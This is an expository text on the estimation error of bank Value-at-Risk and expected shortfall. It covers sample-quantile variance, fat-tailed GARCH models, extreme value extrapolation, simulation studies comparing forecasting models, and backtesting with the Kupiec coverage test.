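Suppose that a bank has n independent daily returns from one distribution and uses historical simulation. The number of days with a return below the true p quantile is binomial, with mean np and variance np(1 − p). The share of such days therefore typically misses p by √(p(1 − p)/n). To convert this error in probability into an error in the return, divide it by f, the density of returns at the quantile, which measures how quickly probability accumulates as the return rises. Squaring the result gives

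variance of the sample quantile ≈ p(1 − p)/(n f²).

Mosteller published this result in 1946. According to *Empirical estimator of diversification quotient* (2025), the earliest work on estimating VaR from the sample quantile is by Bahadur, who showed in 1966 that for independent data the estimate converges to the true value and its errors become normally distributed.

The density matters because it determines how far apart neighbouring observations are. Near the middle of the distribution, the hundredth and the hundred-and-first return are almost equal, so picking the wrong one barely changes the estimate. In the tail, neighbouring losses can be half a percentage point apart. The table applies the formula to the normal distribution and the Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom from the earlier example, both with a volatility of 1 percent and a window of 250 days.

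| Level | Distribution | True VaR (%) | Density f | Standard error (%) | Error as share of VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Normal | 1.64 | 0.103 | 0.13 | 8% |
| 2.5 percent | Normal | 1.96 | 0.058 | 0.17 | 9% |
| 1 percent | Normal | 2.33 | 0.027 | 0.24 | 10% |
| 5 percent | Student-t | 1.51 | 0.080 | 0.17 | 12% |
| 2.5 percent | Student-t | 1.96 | 0.036 | 0.27 | 14% |
| 1 percent | Student-t | 2.65 | 0.012 | 0.51 | 19% |

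Moving from the 5 to the 1 percent level halves √(p(1 − p)), which alone would make the estimate more precise. But under the Student-t, the density also falls by a factor of more than six, so the standard error triples. At the 1 percent level, the Student-t has less than half the density of the normal distribution, so its standard error is more than twice as large. Four times as much data would halve every standard error in the table.

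Fat tails allow a simpler version of the formula. If the probability of a loss beyond x falls like x^(−α), then the density at the VaR is αp/VaR. Substituting this into the variance formula, and treating 1 − p as 1, gives

standard error / VaR ≈ 1/(α√k), where k = np.

Here k is the number of days expected beyond the quantile. Danielsson and Zhou prove the formula in their first proposition for independent data with α above 2, when k grows without limit but k/n, its share of the total number of days, shrinks to zero. The formula does not include n, so a thousand days of data help only as much as the ten expected beyond the 1 percent quantile.

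With α = 3, the relative error is about 21 percent for 250 days, 11 percent for 1,000 days and 5 percent for 5,000 days (20 years). The formula somewhat understates the error at the 1 percent level. For the Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom and 250 days, it gives 16 percent, whereas the table gives 19 percent, because the distribution does not yet follow its limiting power law at that level.

### From an error in VaR to an error in probability

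A bank cares about how often losses will exceed its estimate as well as how far the estimate is from the truth. Danielsson and Zhou take a 1 percent VaR from 1,000 days, so that k = 10. The lowest estimate that a test at the 95 percent confidence level would not reject is the true VaR times 1 − 1.96/(α√10). Because the tail follows a power law, lowering the threshold by this factor multiplies the probability of a larger loss by

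(1 − 1.96/(α√10))^(−α) ≈ 1 + 1.96/√10 = 1.62.

Losses can therefore exceed a statistically acceptable estimate on 1.62 percent of days instead of 1 percent. The approximation does not depend on the tail index. With a fatter tail, the estimate can be further from the true VaR, but the probability of a larger loss also changes more slowly as the threshold moves, and the two effects cancel.

An exact calculation gives a similar answer. For independent draws from any continuous distribution, the probability of a loss beyond the j-th worst of n observations follows a beta distribution with parameters j and n + 1 − j. The central 95 percent range for this probability is about 0.5 to 1.7 percent for the tenth-worst of 1,000 days, and 0.25 to 2.9 percent for the third-worst of 250 days. A bank that estimates a nominal 1 percent VaR from one year of data may therefore get a figure that losses exceed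 anywhere from once in 400 days to once in 35.

The beta distribution has a mean of j/(n + 1), so historical simulation has nearly correct coverage when averaged over many samples of independent data. A model-based forecast doesn't have this property. If returns are normal, losses exceed a 99 percent VaR estimate that is 20 percent too low on 3.1 percent of days, and one that is 20 percent too high on 0.3 percent of days. The average is 1.7 percent, above the 1 percent target, so the two errors do not offset each other.

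Kaji and Kang (2020), in *Controlling Tail Risk Measures with Estimation Error*, show the effect of estimation error with a GARCH model that has the right form. They simulated 1,000 samples of 200 days with normal innovations, estimated the coefficients each time and used the correct normal quantile. Losses exceeded the 5 percent VaR with probability 5.32 percent. A VaR extrapolated from the ten worst fitted innovations had a larger mean squared error, but losses exceeded it with probability only 5.15 percent. At the 1 percent level, the extrapolated VaR was too low, and losses exceeded it with probability 1.53 percent.

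Kaji and Kang suggest building the uncertainty into the forecast. To keep the probability of a violation at or below p, a bank can choose two probabilities, q and r, that add up to p, and report an upper confidence limit that the true q VaR has at most an r chance of exceeding. A violation can happen only if the loss exceeds the true q VaR, which has probability q, or if the true q VaR exceeds the limit, which has probability at most r. The probability of a violation is therefore at most p. With about a year of data on two bank stocks and a Dow Jones index fund, the limits were up to 60 percent higher than the ordinary 5 percent VaR estimates, even though VaR is relatively easy to estimate at that level.

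### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall (ES) uses every loss beyond VaR. The extra observations could make it more precise than VaR, but the largest losses vary greatly, which could make it less precise. Danielsson and Zhou's second proposition gives the variance of the relative error in ES as 2(α − 1)/(α²(α − 2)k), compared with 1/(α²k) for VaR. At the same probability level, the variance for ES is therefore 2(α − 1)/(α − 2) times as large. This ratio is 4 when α = 3 and never falls below 2.

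The comparison that matters for bank capital is between ES at 2.5 percent and VaR at 1 percent, because the Basel Committee replaced the second with the first. ES then has 2.5 times as many observations, so the ratio becomes

4(α − 1)/(5(α − 2)).

ES and VaR estimates are equally precise when α = 6, and ES is less precise for any fatter tail. At 3.31, the mean α that Danielsson and Zhou estimate for US stocks, the variance of ES is 41 percent higher than that of VaR and the standard error 19 percent higher. Some of the stocks have an estimated α below 2, where the proposition does not apply.

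*Evaluating the Precision of Estimators of Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (Dowd and Cotter, 2007) describes earlier studies that also found ES and VaR about equally precise when losses are close to normal, with ES becoming less precise than VaR as tails become heavier. When the tail follows a power law, ES at 2.5 percent is close to a fixed multiple of VaR at 1 percent. In an earlier version of their paper, Danielsson and Zhou calculate this multiple as 1.105 for α = 3 and 1.041 for α = 5. A bank that estimates both measures from the same few days therefore gains little information from the second.

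### Small samples and dependent data

Both propositions describe what happens as k becomes large. With 250 days, k is only 2.5, and the errors are far from normally distributed. For the Student-t example, the true VaR is 2.65 percent, and the exact 95 percent range for the third-worst loss runs from 1.87 to 3.96 percent, or from 29 percent too low to 49 percent too high. A symmetric range of 1.96 standard errors would be 38 percent either way, which understates the risk of a large overestimate. Dowd and Cotter also warn against relying on the normal approximation at the sample sizes that risk managers use. Danielsson and Zhou conclude that the estimators need half a century of daily data to reach their large-sample behaviour.

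The assumption of independent data is further from reality. Danielsson and Zhou call it the best case, since a bank that also has to estimate how volatility changes faces more uncertainty. Volatility clustering makes large losses arrive together, so ten bad days may come from a single episode. If violations on nearby days are correlated, the variance of the number of violations is np(1 − p) multiplied by

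1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …),

where ρ_j is the correlation between violations j days apart.

This factor can be large, as in the earlier example of calm and turbulent days with volatilities of 1 and 3 percent. Suppose that turbulent spells last 50 trading days on average and calm ones 450, each with a constant daily chance of ending. Violations of the pooled 1 percent VaR on nearby days then have a correlation of about 0.09, which falls by only 2 percent for each additional day between them. This makes the factor about 9, so four years of data give roughly the precision of 110 independent days, and the independent-data formula gives standard errors that are about a third of the correct size.

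Chen and Tang (2005), in *Nonparametric Inference of Value-at-Risk for Dependent Financial Returns*, develop standard errors that allow for dependence between returns. These help a bank judge how precise an unconditional VaR estimate is.

Dependence can also come from the way a bank prepares its data. For a ten-day VaR, banks often calculate overlapping ten-day returns, so one very bad day appears in ten consecutive observations. Danielsson and Zhou prove that using overlapping H-day returns multiplies the variance of the estimate's relative error by H. For H = 10, an estimate based on the ten worst of 1,000 overlapping returns is only as precise as one based on a single independent tail observation. Multiplying a one-day VaR by the square root of ten avoids this problem, but is exact only for independent normal returns.

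### The length of the window

In 250 days of returns, a bank can expect two or three losses beyond the true 1 percent VaR. Even if returns are independent, there is an 8 percent chance that the window contains no such losses and a 29 percent chance that it contains at most one. A longer window solves this problem only if returns on the added days have a similar distribution to tomorrow's return.

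A bank might estimate Value-at-Risk from the last 250 days of returns or the last 500. Doubling the window cuts the sampling error by 29 percent. But if tomorrow's volatility equals the past year's average, and volatility in the year before differed from that average by a fraction d, the longer window also adds a bias of about d/2, because half of its observations have the wrong scale. For normal returns, the longer window has the larger total error once d exceeds about 14 percent. For Student-t returns with 4 degrees of freedom, whose tail is harder to estimate, the threshold is about 27 percent. Share-price volatility often changes by more than that from one year to the next.

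Large changes in volatility make the sampling error almost irrelevant. If volatility was 2 percent in the older year and 1 percent in the recent one, the 500-day window gives a 1 percent VaR of about 4.1 percent for normal returns, when the correct figure is 2.3 percent. If the two years are reversed, the window still gives 4.1 percent, but the correct figure is 4.7 percent. The bias is smaller when risk has risen because the recent turbulent days supply most of the extreme losses, but this is also when understating VaR does a bank the most harm.

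Filtering the returns by volatility first eases this trade-off. The choice of window then depends on how stable the shape of the innovation distribution is and how well the volatility model works.

### How changing volatility and fat tails become confused

For a GARCH(1,1) model with normal innovations, a formula gives the size of the fat tail that changing volatility creates by itself. The kurtosis of returns is 3 times the average of σ_t⁴ divided by the square of the average of σ_t². Tomorrow's variance equals ω + (az² + b)σ_t², and for a normal z the average of (az² + b)² is (a + b)² + 2a². Solving for the long-run average of σ_t⁴ gives

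kurtosis = 3(1 − (a + b)²)/(1 − (a + b)² − 2a²).

The worked example's values, a = 0.10 and b = 0.88, give a kurtosis of 6.1, about twice that of the normal distribution. The kurtosis is very sensitive to a. If a + b stays at 0.98, it is 3.4 when a = 0.05, 11 when a = 0.12 and about 300 when a = 0.14. It becomes infinite when a is just above 0.14.

Mikosch and Straumann (2004), in *Stable Limits of Martingale Transforms*, point out that returns in a GARCH process can have a power-law tail even when the innovations are normal. For a = 0.10 and b = 0.88, the tail index is about 5.6. Actual share returns have an index nearer 3, which is consistent with the finding, cited by Sun and Zhou (2012) in *How to apply GARCH model in risk management*, that GARCH with normal innovations generates tails much thinner than those in real data.

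Dividing the fat tail between volatility and innovations is difficult because different combinations can look alike. If the innovations have kurtosis K, the formula becomes

kurtosis = K(1 − (a + b)²)/(1 − (a + b)² − (K − 1)a²).

A model with a = 0.10 and Student-t innovations with 10 degrees of freedom (K = 4) has a kurtosis of 16.5, close to the 17 in the NASDAQ sample. A model with normal innovations and a = 0.127 also comes close if a + b is again 0.98, but the two models give different VaR forecasts. If volatility starts at 1 percent, the 1 percent VaR after a 4 percent loss is 3.9 percent in the Student-t model and 4.0 percent in the normal one. After a day with no price change, the figures are 2.3 and 2.2 percent, a gap of 7 percent before rounding. The normal model makes up for its thin tail by reacting more strongly to shocks, and it then understates risk in calm periods.

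*When Tails Are Heavy* (Prono, 2025) describes the same confusion in estimation. When a bank fits a GARCH model with a normal likelihood, only the coefficient a can account for fat tails, so it has to represent both the reaction of volatility to shocks and the extreme innovations themselves. A Student-t likelihood adds a separate parameter for the innovations. But if their true distribution has another shape, such as a skewed one, the estimate of a is biased, and more data will not remove the bias. The normal likelihood avoids this bias but gives less precise estimates.

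Errors in estimating volatility can also make innovations look fat-tailed when they are not, because banks calculate the innovations from estimated volatility. Suppose the innovations are normal, but true volatility is 25 percent above the estimate on half the days and 25 percent below it on the other half. The calculated innovations then have a kurtosis of 3.7, about the same as a Student-t with 13 degrees of freedom. Their 1 percent quantile is 2.58 estimated standard deviations, instead of 2.33. A bank that used 2.58 every day would have the right number of violations overall, but its VaR would be 11 percent too low when volatility was above the estimate and 48 percent too high when it was below.

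### Why fat tails slow the estimation of GARCH coefficients

GARCH models use every day's return, not just the rare tail events, to estimate the volatility equation. With a normal likelihood, however, the estimates depend on squared returns, which fat tails make erratic. In the equations that determine the coefficients, each day contributes a term proportional to z_t² − 1, where z_t is that day's innovation. The variance of z_t² − 1 is E(z⁴) − 1, where E(z⁴) is the kurtosis of the innovations, or their average fourth power.

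If this kurtosis is finite, four times as much data halves the standard errors, as usual. Their size still depends on how fat the tail is. E(z⁴) − 1 is 2 for normal innovations and 8 for a Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom, so the standard errors are twice as large with the Student-t, and a bank needs four times as many days for the same precision.

If the innovations have a tail index below 4, their fourth moment is infinite and the rule fails. Hall and Yao (2003), in *Inference in ARCH and GARCH models with heavy-tailed errors*, proved that the estimates are then not normally distributed, even in very large samples. A few extreme days dominate the sum, so averaging over more days reduces the errors only slowly. Mikosch and Straumann, who obtained the same result by a different route, give the rate at which the errors shrink as roughly n^(1 − 1/κ), where κ is the tail index of the squared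 innovations, half that of the innovations.

For innovations with a tail index of 3, estimation errors fall like n^(−1/3), so halving them takes eight times as much data. Confidence intervals based on the normal distribution are also wrong, as are those from the standard bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data. Hall and Yao instead used a bootstrap with smaller subsamples.

It is uncertain whether share returns have the finite fourth moment that the usual standard errors require, which corresponds to a tail index above 4. McNeil and Frey's estimate for S&P 500 losses implies an innovation tail index of about 4.5, just above that threshold. Prono, using data up to recent years, finds that estimates for daily S&P 500 returns no longer support a finite fourth moment. These estimates are close enough to the threshold that a bank cannot safely rely on the usual standard errors.

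Errors in the coefficients distort the forecast most when volatility is changing. Suppose the true values are a = 0.10 and b = 0.88, but a bank estimates 0.12 and 0.86. Starting from a volatility of 1 percent, both models forecast 1 percent again after a 1 percent move. After a 4 percent loss, the correct forecast is 1.58 percent and the bank's is 1.67 percent, about 6 percent too high.

Researchers have proposed estimators that are less sensitive to extreme days. Hill (2015), in *Robust estimation and inference for heavy tailed GARCH*, trims the most extreme observations, so estimation errors can shrink almost as fast as in the thin-tailed case. Prono keeps the Student-t likelihood but sets the model's long-run variance equal to the sample variance. When returns have an infinite fourth moment, this removes the bias from assuming the wrong distribution, although convergence is slow. Both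 methods estimate only the volatility equation, so the bank must still estimate the 1 percent quantile of the innovations.

### What extrapolation gains and risks

A bank can use extreme value theory to extrapolate into the far tail from a less extreme quantile, which it can estimate fairly precisely. In a power-law tail with exponent α, the 1 percent VaR is 10^(1/α) times the 10 percent VaR, or about 2.15 times when α = 3.

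The gain depends on how well the bank knows α. Suppose that the tail follows an exact power law with α = 3 beyond the 10 percent quantile, and that the bank has 1,000 independent days. The sample 1 percent quantile has a relative error of 11 percent. If the bank knew α, it could use the 100 days beyond the 10 percent quantile, and the error would fall to 3 percent. If it has to estimate α from the same 100 days with the Hill estimator, the relative error is

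(1/α)√((1 + L²)/100), where L = ln 10 = 2.3,

or about 8 percent. The 100 observations are then worth about 16 beyond the quantile, instead of the 10 that historical simulation uses. Most of the potential gain is lost to uncertainty about the tail index.

Uncertainty about the shape parameter ξ matters more further into the tail. In McNeil and Frey's fit to S&P 500 innovations, changing ξ by one standard error in either direction, with β fixed, gives a range of 2.7 to 3.2 standard deviations for the 1 percent quantile and 4.6 to 7.7 for the 0.1 percent quantile. These ranges are somewhat too wide, because errors in the two parameters partly offset each other. Still, the sample quantile is not a useful alternative at 0.1 percent, since 1,000 days contain only one such loss on average.

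The other risk is that the power law does not hold at the starting point. For a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom, multiplying the 10 percent quantile by 10^(1/4) gives a 1 percent VaR that is 27 percent too low, even though the tail index is exactly right. Starting from the 2.5 percent quantile reduces the shortfall to 7 percent but leaves 25 of 1,000 observations in the tail. More data at the same starting point would not remove this bias.

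Danielsson and Zhou suggest estimating ES at the 10 percent level and multiplying it by a fixed number to get the 1 percent VaR. The power law implies multipliers of 1.27 for α = 5 and 1.51 for α = 2.5, and they choose 1.5 to be conservative. Because the multiplier is fixed, the bank avoids the error of estimating the tail index. For a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom, 1.5 is almost exactly right, whereas the power-law formula gives 1.33. The fixed multiplier makes the estimate steadier, but leaves a bias for other distributions.

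Extrapolation does not require independent data. Drees proves in *Extreme quantile estimation for dependent data, with applications to finance* that a class of extreme quantile estimators is asymptotically normal for many common time-series models, and derives confidence intervals for them. The proof concerns large samples, however, and a bank that wants to forecast tomorrow's loss must still filter its returns by volatility first.

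## Simulations in which the true Value-at-Risk is known

On real data, a bank can compare a VaR forecast only with the return that followed, because nobody knows the distribution that produced that return. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the distribution, so the true VaR is known. The researcher specifies a process, such as a GARCH model with stated coefficients and Student-t innovations, and randomly generates, say, 1,000 daily returns from it. The process also determines the volatility for day 1,001 and the 1 percent quantile of the innovations, which together give the true VaR for that day. The researcher gives each forecasting method only the returns and compares its forecast with the true VaR. Repeating this many times with new random returns shows how far the forecasts typically are from the truth and whether they err in one direction. Every repetition gives a usable error,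 whereas 1,000 days of real data contain only about ten violations of a 1 percent VaR.

### Historical simulation on independent returns

Danielsson and Zhou drew samples of 200 to 100,000 independent daily returns from Student-t distributions, estimated the 1 percent VaR by historical simulation and divided each estimate by the true value. They repeated each experiment 20 million times because they wanted to find the range that contains 99 percent of the estimates. They calculated that it takes about 14 million repetitions to estimate the ends of that range to within 0.1 percent.

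The 2015 column *Why is risk so hard to measure?* sets the true VaR at 100 and covers samples from 100 days to 20 years. For a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose tails resemble those of many shares' returns, 99 percent of the estimates from about a year of data fell between 64 and 216. With four years of data, the range was 76 to 143. Two one-year samples from the same distribution could therefore give VaR estimates that differ by a factor of three. The column describes estimates from the smallest samples as "almost indistinguishable from random noise".

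The table compares the standard errors from these experiments with the formula 1/(α√k) from the previous section, where k is the expected number of days with losses beyond the VaR. The true VaR equals 1 in the Student-t rows. The last three rows come from actual US shares, and the next subsection explains them.

| Returns | Days | Formula | Standard error found | 99 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
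| Student-t, α = 2.5 | 300 | 23% | 33% | 0.61 to 2.46 |
| Student-t, α = 2.5 | 1,000 | 13% | 15% | 0.74 to 1.51 |
| Student-t, α = 3 | 300 | 19% | 27% | 0.64 to 2.16 |
| Student-t, α = 3 | 1,000 | 11% | 12% | 0.77 to 1.43 |
| Student-t, α = 5 | 300 | 12% | 18% | 0.72 to 1.70 |
| Student-t, α = 5 | 1,000 | 6% | 9% | 0.82 to 1.29 |
| US stocks, mean α = 3.31 | 300 | 17% | 21% | 0.65 to 1.49 |
| US stocks, mean α = 3.31 | 1,000 | 10% | 13% | 0.74 to 1.35 |
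| US stocks, mean α = 3.31 | 5,000 | 4% | 7% | 0.84 to 1.20 |

The formula understates the error in every row. In the Student-t rows, the gap comes from the small k and from the power law holding only approximately at the 1 percent quantile, not from dependence, because the returns are independent. For α = 5 and 1,000 days, the formula gives an error of 6 percent. Using the actual Student-t density at the 1 percent quantile gives 8.6 percent, close to the simulated 9 percent. With 50 years of data, the simulated errors are 4 percent for α = 2.5 and 2 percent for α = 5, matching the formula to the nearest percent.

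The intervals are also lopsided, like the exact range for the third-worst loss in the previous section. With 300 days and α = 3, an estimate can be 36 percent too low or 116 percent too high, and the average estimate is 9 percent above the true VaR.

Danielsson and Zhou used the same design to test their shortcut, which estimates the 1 percent VaR as 1.5 times the expected shortfall at the 10 percent level. With 300 days and α = 3, the shortcut cut the standard error from 27 to 14 percent and narrowed the interval to 0.69 to 1.46. However, it has a bias that more data does not remove. For α = 2.5, its estimates were on average 7 percent too low with 300 days and still 6 percent too low with ten years, while ordinary historical simulation with ten years was on average only 1 percent too high. The shortcut still had the narrower interval with ten years, at 0.81 to 1.15 compared with 0.82 to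 1.28.

### Resampled returns of US stocks

Real share returns are not independent draws from a Student-t distribution, so Danielsson and Zhou also resampled the returns of US stocks from 1926 to 2014. The true VaR of these returns is unknown, so the experiment measures only how much an estimate would vary between samples similar to the observed one.

They kept stocks that had at least 600 days of returns, started with a price above $5 and were not among the very smallest companies. They split each stock's history into separate samples of 300, 1,000 or 5,000 days, which gave 77,669 samples of the shortest length and 2,538 of the longest. From each sample, they built new series of the same length by joining randomly chosen blocks of consecutive days. This procedure, called a block bootstrap, keeps volatility clustering within each block. They estimated VaR by historical simulation from every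 new series and measured the spread of the estimates, with the VaR scaled to 1. The table shows the averages across all samples.

With 300 days of data, the 99 percent interval for a 1 percent VaR runs from 0.65 to 1.49. With 5,000 days, or 20 years, it still runs from 0.84 to 1.20. The standard errors exceed those from the formula by about a fifth at 300 days and by about two-thirds at 5,000 days. The small-sample problem in the Student-t experiments would instead make this gap shrink as the sample grows.

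Two other explanations, the variation in tail index between stocks and the clustering of volatility, fit better. The tail index ranges from 1.71 to 5.78, and the formula gives an error of 8.3 percent at the low end and 2.4 percent at the high end. The average is 5.4 percent, compared with 4.3 percent at the mean index. Volatility clustering, which the formula ignores, probably accounts for much of the rest. Ten years of independent draws from a Student-t with α = 3 gave an interval of 0.84 to 1.23, about the same as the interval from 20 years of actual returns. The block bootstrap also breaks any dependence that lasts longer than a block, so even the 7 percent may be too low.

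The 300-day interval probably understates the uncertainty too, for a different reason. A resampled series cannot contain a loss worse than the worst one in the original sample, which limits how high the estimate can go. The interval's upper end is 1.49, well below the 1.70 to 2.46 in the Student-t simulations. The results for expected shortfall also suggest this problem. At the 1 percent level with 300 days, the bootstrap gave expected shortfall a smaller standard error than VaR, 16 percent compared with 21. In the Student-t simulations, expected shortfall was always the less precise of the two, mainly because of rare huge losses, which a bootstrap cannot produce if they are missing from the sample.

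### Confidence intervals when volatility changes

The experiments so far concern the VaR of a fixed distribution, but a bank needs tomorrow's VaR, which changes with volatility. In *Estimation Risk in Financial Risk Management*, Christoffersen and Gonçalves (2005) simulated returns from GARCH processes to study whether a bank can attach a reliable confidence interval to each day's forecast.

Their interval allows for errors in the estimated GARCH coefficients. The bank fits the model to its returns and computes the innovations. It generates an artificial return history by drawing from those innovations at random and feeding them through the fitted equation. It fits the model again to the artificial history, which gives slightly different coefficients, and applies these to the actual returns to get another forecast of tomorrow's VaR. After many repetitions, the middle 90 percent of the forecasts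 form the interval. Because every forecast starts from the actual returns, the interval reflects current market conditions.

In a simulation, the researcher can check how often a confidence interval for VaR contains the true value. Methods that model changing volatility did better than plain historical simulation, whose intervals were too narrow and contained the true VaR far less often than they should.

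In the earlier example of calm and turbulent days, the pooled 1 percent VaR is 3.85 percent. With 1,000 days, the formula for independent data gives a 90 percent interval of about 3.0 to 4.7 percent. This interval never contains the true VaR, which is 2.33 percent on calm days and 6.98 percent on turbulent days. More data would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Historical simulation can therefore look precise when it is very inaccurate, because the interval measures only sampling error and does not account for changes in volatility.

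### How the best model changes with the process

Danielsson and Zhou studied only historical simulation because, they argue, a parametric model does well when it is close to the process that generates the returns, and no such model does well for every process. Liu and Luger tested this directly by running 14 models on eight processes. In each process, volatility follows

σ_t^1.5 = 0.05 + 0.85 σ_{t−1}^1.5 + 0.10 (|r_{t−1}| − θ r_{t−1})^1.5.

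When θ is 0, gains and losses of the same size raise volatility equally. When θ is 0.5, a loss adds about five times as much to the right-hand side as an equal gain. The innovations follow a Student-t distribution with 20 degrees of freedom (thin tails) or 5 (fat tails), and are either symmetric or strongly skewed towards losses. The process uses a power of 1.5, between the 2 of a GARCH model and the 1 of models for absolute returns, so none of the 14 models matches it exactly.

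For each process, Liu and Luger generated 1,000 series of 1,250 days, about five years, and measured the average absolute gap between each model's forecast of the next day's VaR and the true value. The table shows this error at the 1 percent level for five of the models, with the lowest in each row in bold. The errors are in the same units as the returns, which can be read as percent. Typical volatility is between 0.8 and 0.9 percent when θ is 0. The last column is the version of Liu and Luger's own quantile-based method that lets losses and gains have different effects.

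| Response to losses | Innovations | GARCH, normal | GARCH, Student-t | GARCH, skewed t | EGARCH, normal | Quantile-based scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as gains | Thin, symmetric | 0.086 | **0.071** | 0.080 | 0.093 | 0.118 |
| Same as gains | Thin, skewed | 0.477 | 0.392 | **0.099** | 0.480 | 0.143 |
| Same as gains | Fat, symmetric | 0.241 | **0.103** | 0.111 | 0.245 | 0.157 |
| Same as gains | Fat, skewed | 0.766 | 0.602 | **0.150** | 0.772 | 0.207 |
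| Stronger | Thin, symmetric | 0.202 | 0.200 | 0.205 | **0.105** | 0.124 |
| Stronger | Thin, skewed | 0.539 | 0.440 | 0.211 | 0.558 | **0.172** |
| Stronger | Fat, symmetric | 0.299 | 0.221 | 0.226 | 0.262 | **0.170** |
| Stronger | Fat, skewed | 0.879 | 0.682 | **0.239** | 0.901 | 0.255 |

With fat, skewed tails and no asymmetric response, normal GARCH has an error of 0.766 and skewed-t GARCH has an error of 0.150. Nearly all of normal GARCH's error comes from using the wrong quantile. The 1 percent quantile of these innovations is 3.29 standard deviations below zero, compared with 2.33 for the normal distribution. Multiplying the 0.96 difference by a typical volatility of 0.8 gives 0.77. A bank using the normal quantile would set VaR about 29 percent too low and see violations on 2.7 percent of days, even if its volatility forecasts were perfect.

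More data does not fix this kind of error. When Liu and Luger repeated the experiment with only 250 days, the error of normal GARCH was 0.776, almost the same as with 1,250 days. The error of skewed-t GARCH, which comes from estimating the coefficients, was 0.329, more than twice as large as with 1,250 days.

When tails are thin and symmetric, the simpler Student-t model does slightly better than the skewed one, by 0.071 to 0.080, because the skewed model has to estimate a parameter whose true value is zero. Ignoring skewness when it is present worsens performance by much more, about 0.3 with thin tails and 0.45 with fat ones. At 1,250 days, the extra parameter is therefore worth including unless the bank has good evidence that the innovations are symmetric.

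The ranking changes again when volatility responds more strongly to losses than to gains. With thin symmetric tails, all three GARCH models have errors of about 0.2, whichever distribution they use, because their volatility forecasts treat gains and losses alike. EGARCH with normal innovations halves this error. When the innovations are skewed, however, the same EGARCH model is among the worst because it uses the wrong quantile, even though it has the right kind of volatility equation. The quantile-based method is best in two of the four rows with a stronger response to losses and close to the best in the other two.

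The GJR model also has a separate coefficient for losses, yet in these simulations its errors hardly differ from those of plain GARCH. With Student-t innovations, the two models' errors are identical to three decimals in all four rows where volatility responds more strongly to losses. Because the simulated asymmetry is strong, the identical errors suggest that the estimation left the extra coefficient close to zero. The results may therefore understate what a well-estimated GJR model can do.

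Models that estimate the 1 percent quantile directly do worse than a GARCH model with the right distribution but better than one with the wrong distribution. When tails were thin and symmetric and volatility responded equally to gains and losses, a model that extends CAViaR to expected shortfall had an error of 0.153, and a score-driven model had an error of 0.283, four times that of Student-t GARCH. Both models rely heavily on the 12 or 13 violations in a 1,250-day window. When tails were fat and skewed, their errors were 0.344 and 0.429, compared with 0.602 for Student-t GARCH.

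The ranking also depends on the VaR level. With fat symmetric tails, normal GARCH has more than twice the error of Student-t GARCH at 1 percent. The gap narrows at 2.5 percent, where the errors are 0.087 and 0.068, because the normal and Student-t quantiles are nearly equal at that level. With fat, skewed tails, the two models are equally poor at 2.5 percent, and the normal model has the smaller error at 5 percent, 0.153 compared with 0.218.

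The best method also depends on the length of the window. When volatility responds more strongly to losses and the tails are fat and symmetric, the quantile-based method beats Student-t GARCH at 1,250 days, scoring 0.170 compared with 0.221 (lower is better). At 250 days, the Student-t GJR model is slightly ahead of the quantile-based method, at 0.316 compared with 0.335. A GARCH or EGARCH model is usually best in the other 250-day experiments as well, because a short window has too few observations for the more flexible method to outperform them.

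Liu and Luger also tested five pairs of quantiles for defining the scale in their method, from the 5 and 95 percent quantiles to the 25 and 75 percent ones. No pair was best for every process, and the average of the five forecasts usually had a smaller error than any single forecast. For example, with 250 days of data, thin symmetric tails and an equal response, individual pairs had errors of 0.228 to 0.246 in the symmetric version of the method, while averaging the forecasts gave an error of 0.215. Averaging helped less with more data.

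Across the eight rows of the table, the skewed-t GARCH model's error is at most twice the lowest in the row, and the quantile-based method's is at most 1.7 times the lowest. Normal GARCH's error can be five times the lowest. A bank that does not know which process generates its returns might reasonably prefer a model that avoids very large errors, even if it is rarely the most accurate.

A bank cannot use the simulations to learn which row of the table describes its portfolio. The results depend on the processes that the researchers chose, and some of those choices are extreme. In the fat, skewed case, the 1 percent quantile for losses is 3.29 standard deviations, twice the 1.64 for gains. McNeil and Frey estimated 2.93 for S&P 500 losses, which would reduce normal GARCH's error from 0.77 to about 0.5. Liu and Luger based the power of 1.5 on a 1993 study that estimated 1.43 for S&P 500 returns,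 but the other settings are illustrative.

Every process also keeps its coefficients fixed for the whole sample, so a return from five years ago is as informative about them as one from last week. This favours long windows and models with many parameters. In a real market, a change in regulation, a crisis or a new kind of trading may shift the coefficients, and a bank has to infer the process from returns without knowing the true VaR.

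## Why a 1 percent or 2.5 percent forecast is hard to check

A bank never learns its portfolio's true VaR, so it can only backtest, or compare past forecasts with the losses that followed. Each day adds one observation of whether the loss exceeded the forecast, and at the levels banks use, it almost never does.

### What a backtest observes

Let I_t equal 1 if the loss on day t exceeds the forecast VaR, and 0 otherwise. A backtest over T days produces a string of T zeros and ones. In a year of 250 trading days, losses exceed a correct 1 percent VaR on 2.5 days on average, and a correct 2.5 percent VaR on about six. The string does not record the size of losses, so a loss just above VaR counts the same as a loss five times as large, and a loss just below VaR counts the same as a gain.

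If the forecasts are right every day, the string behaves like repeated tosses of a biased coin that lands on 1 with probability p, whatever happened before. Pajhede (2017), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, states this requirement as two criteria and their combination:

- Unconditional coverage means that Pr(I_t = 1) = p, so violations occur at the right rate on average.
- Independence means that Pr(I_t = 1 | past) = Pr(I_t = 1), so nothing known the evening before changes the chance of a violation.
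- Conditional coverage means that Pr(I_t = 1 | past) = p, so the chance of a violation is p on every single day.

### Tests of coverage and independence

The standard test of unconditional coverage comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. Its null hypothesis is that the violation probability equals p. If x violations occur in T days, the test compares the likelihood of the string at p with its likelihood at the observed rate, x/T:

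LR = −2 ln { p^x (1 − p)^(T−x) / [(x/T)^x (1 − x/T)^(T−x)] }.

Under the null hypothesis, LR approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so the test rejects at the 5 percent level when LR exceeds 3.84. For a 1 percent VaR, the test accepts 1 to 6 violations in 250 days, or observed rates from 0.4 to 2.4 percent, and 5 to 16 violations in 1,000 days. For a 2.5 percent VaR, it accepts 3 to 11 violations in 250 days and 16 to 35 in 1,000.

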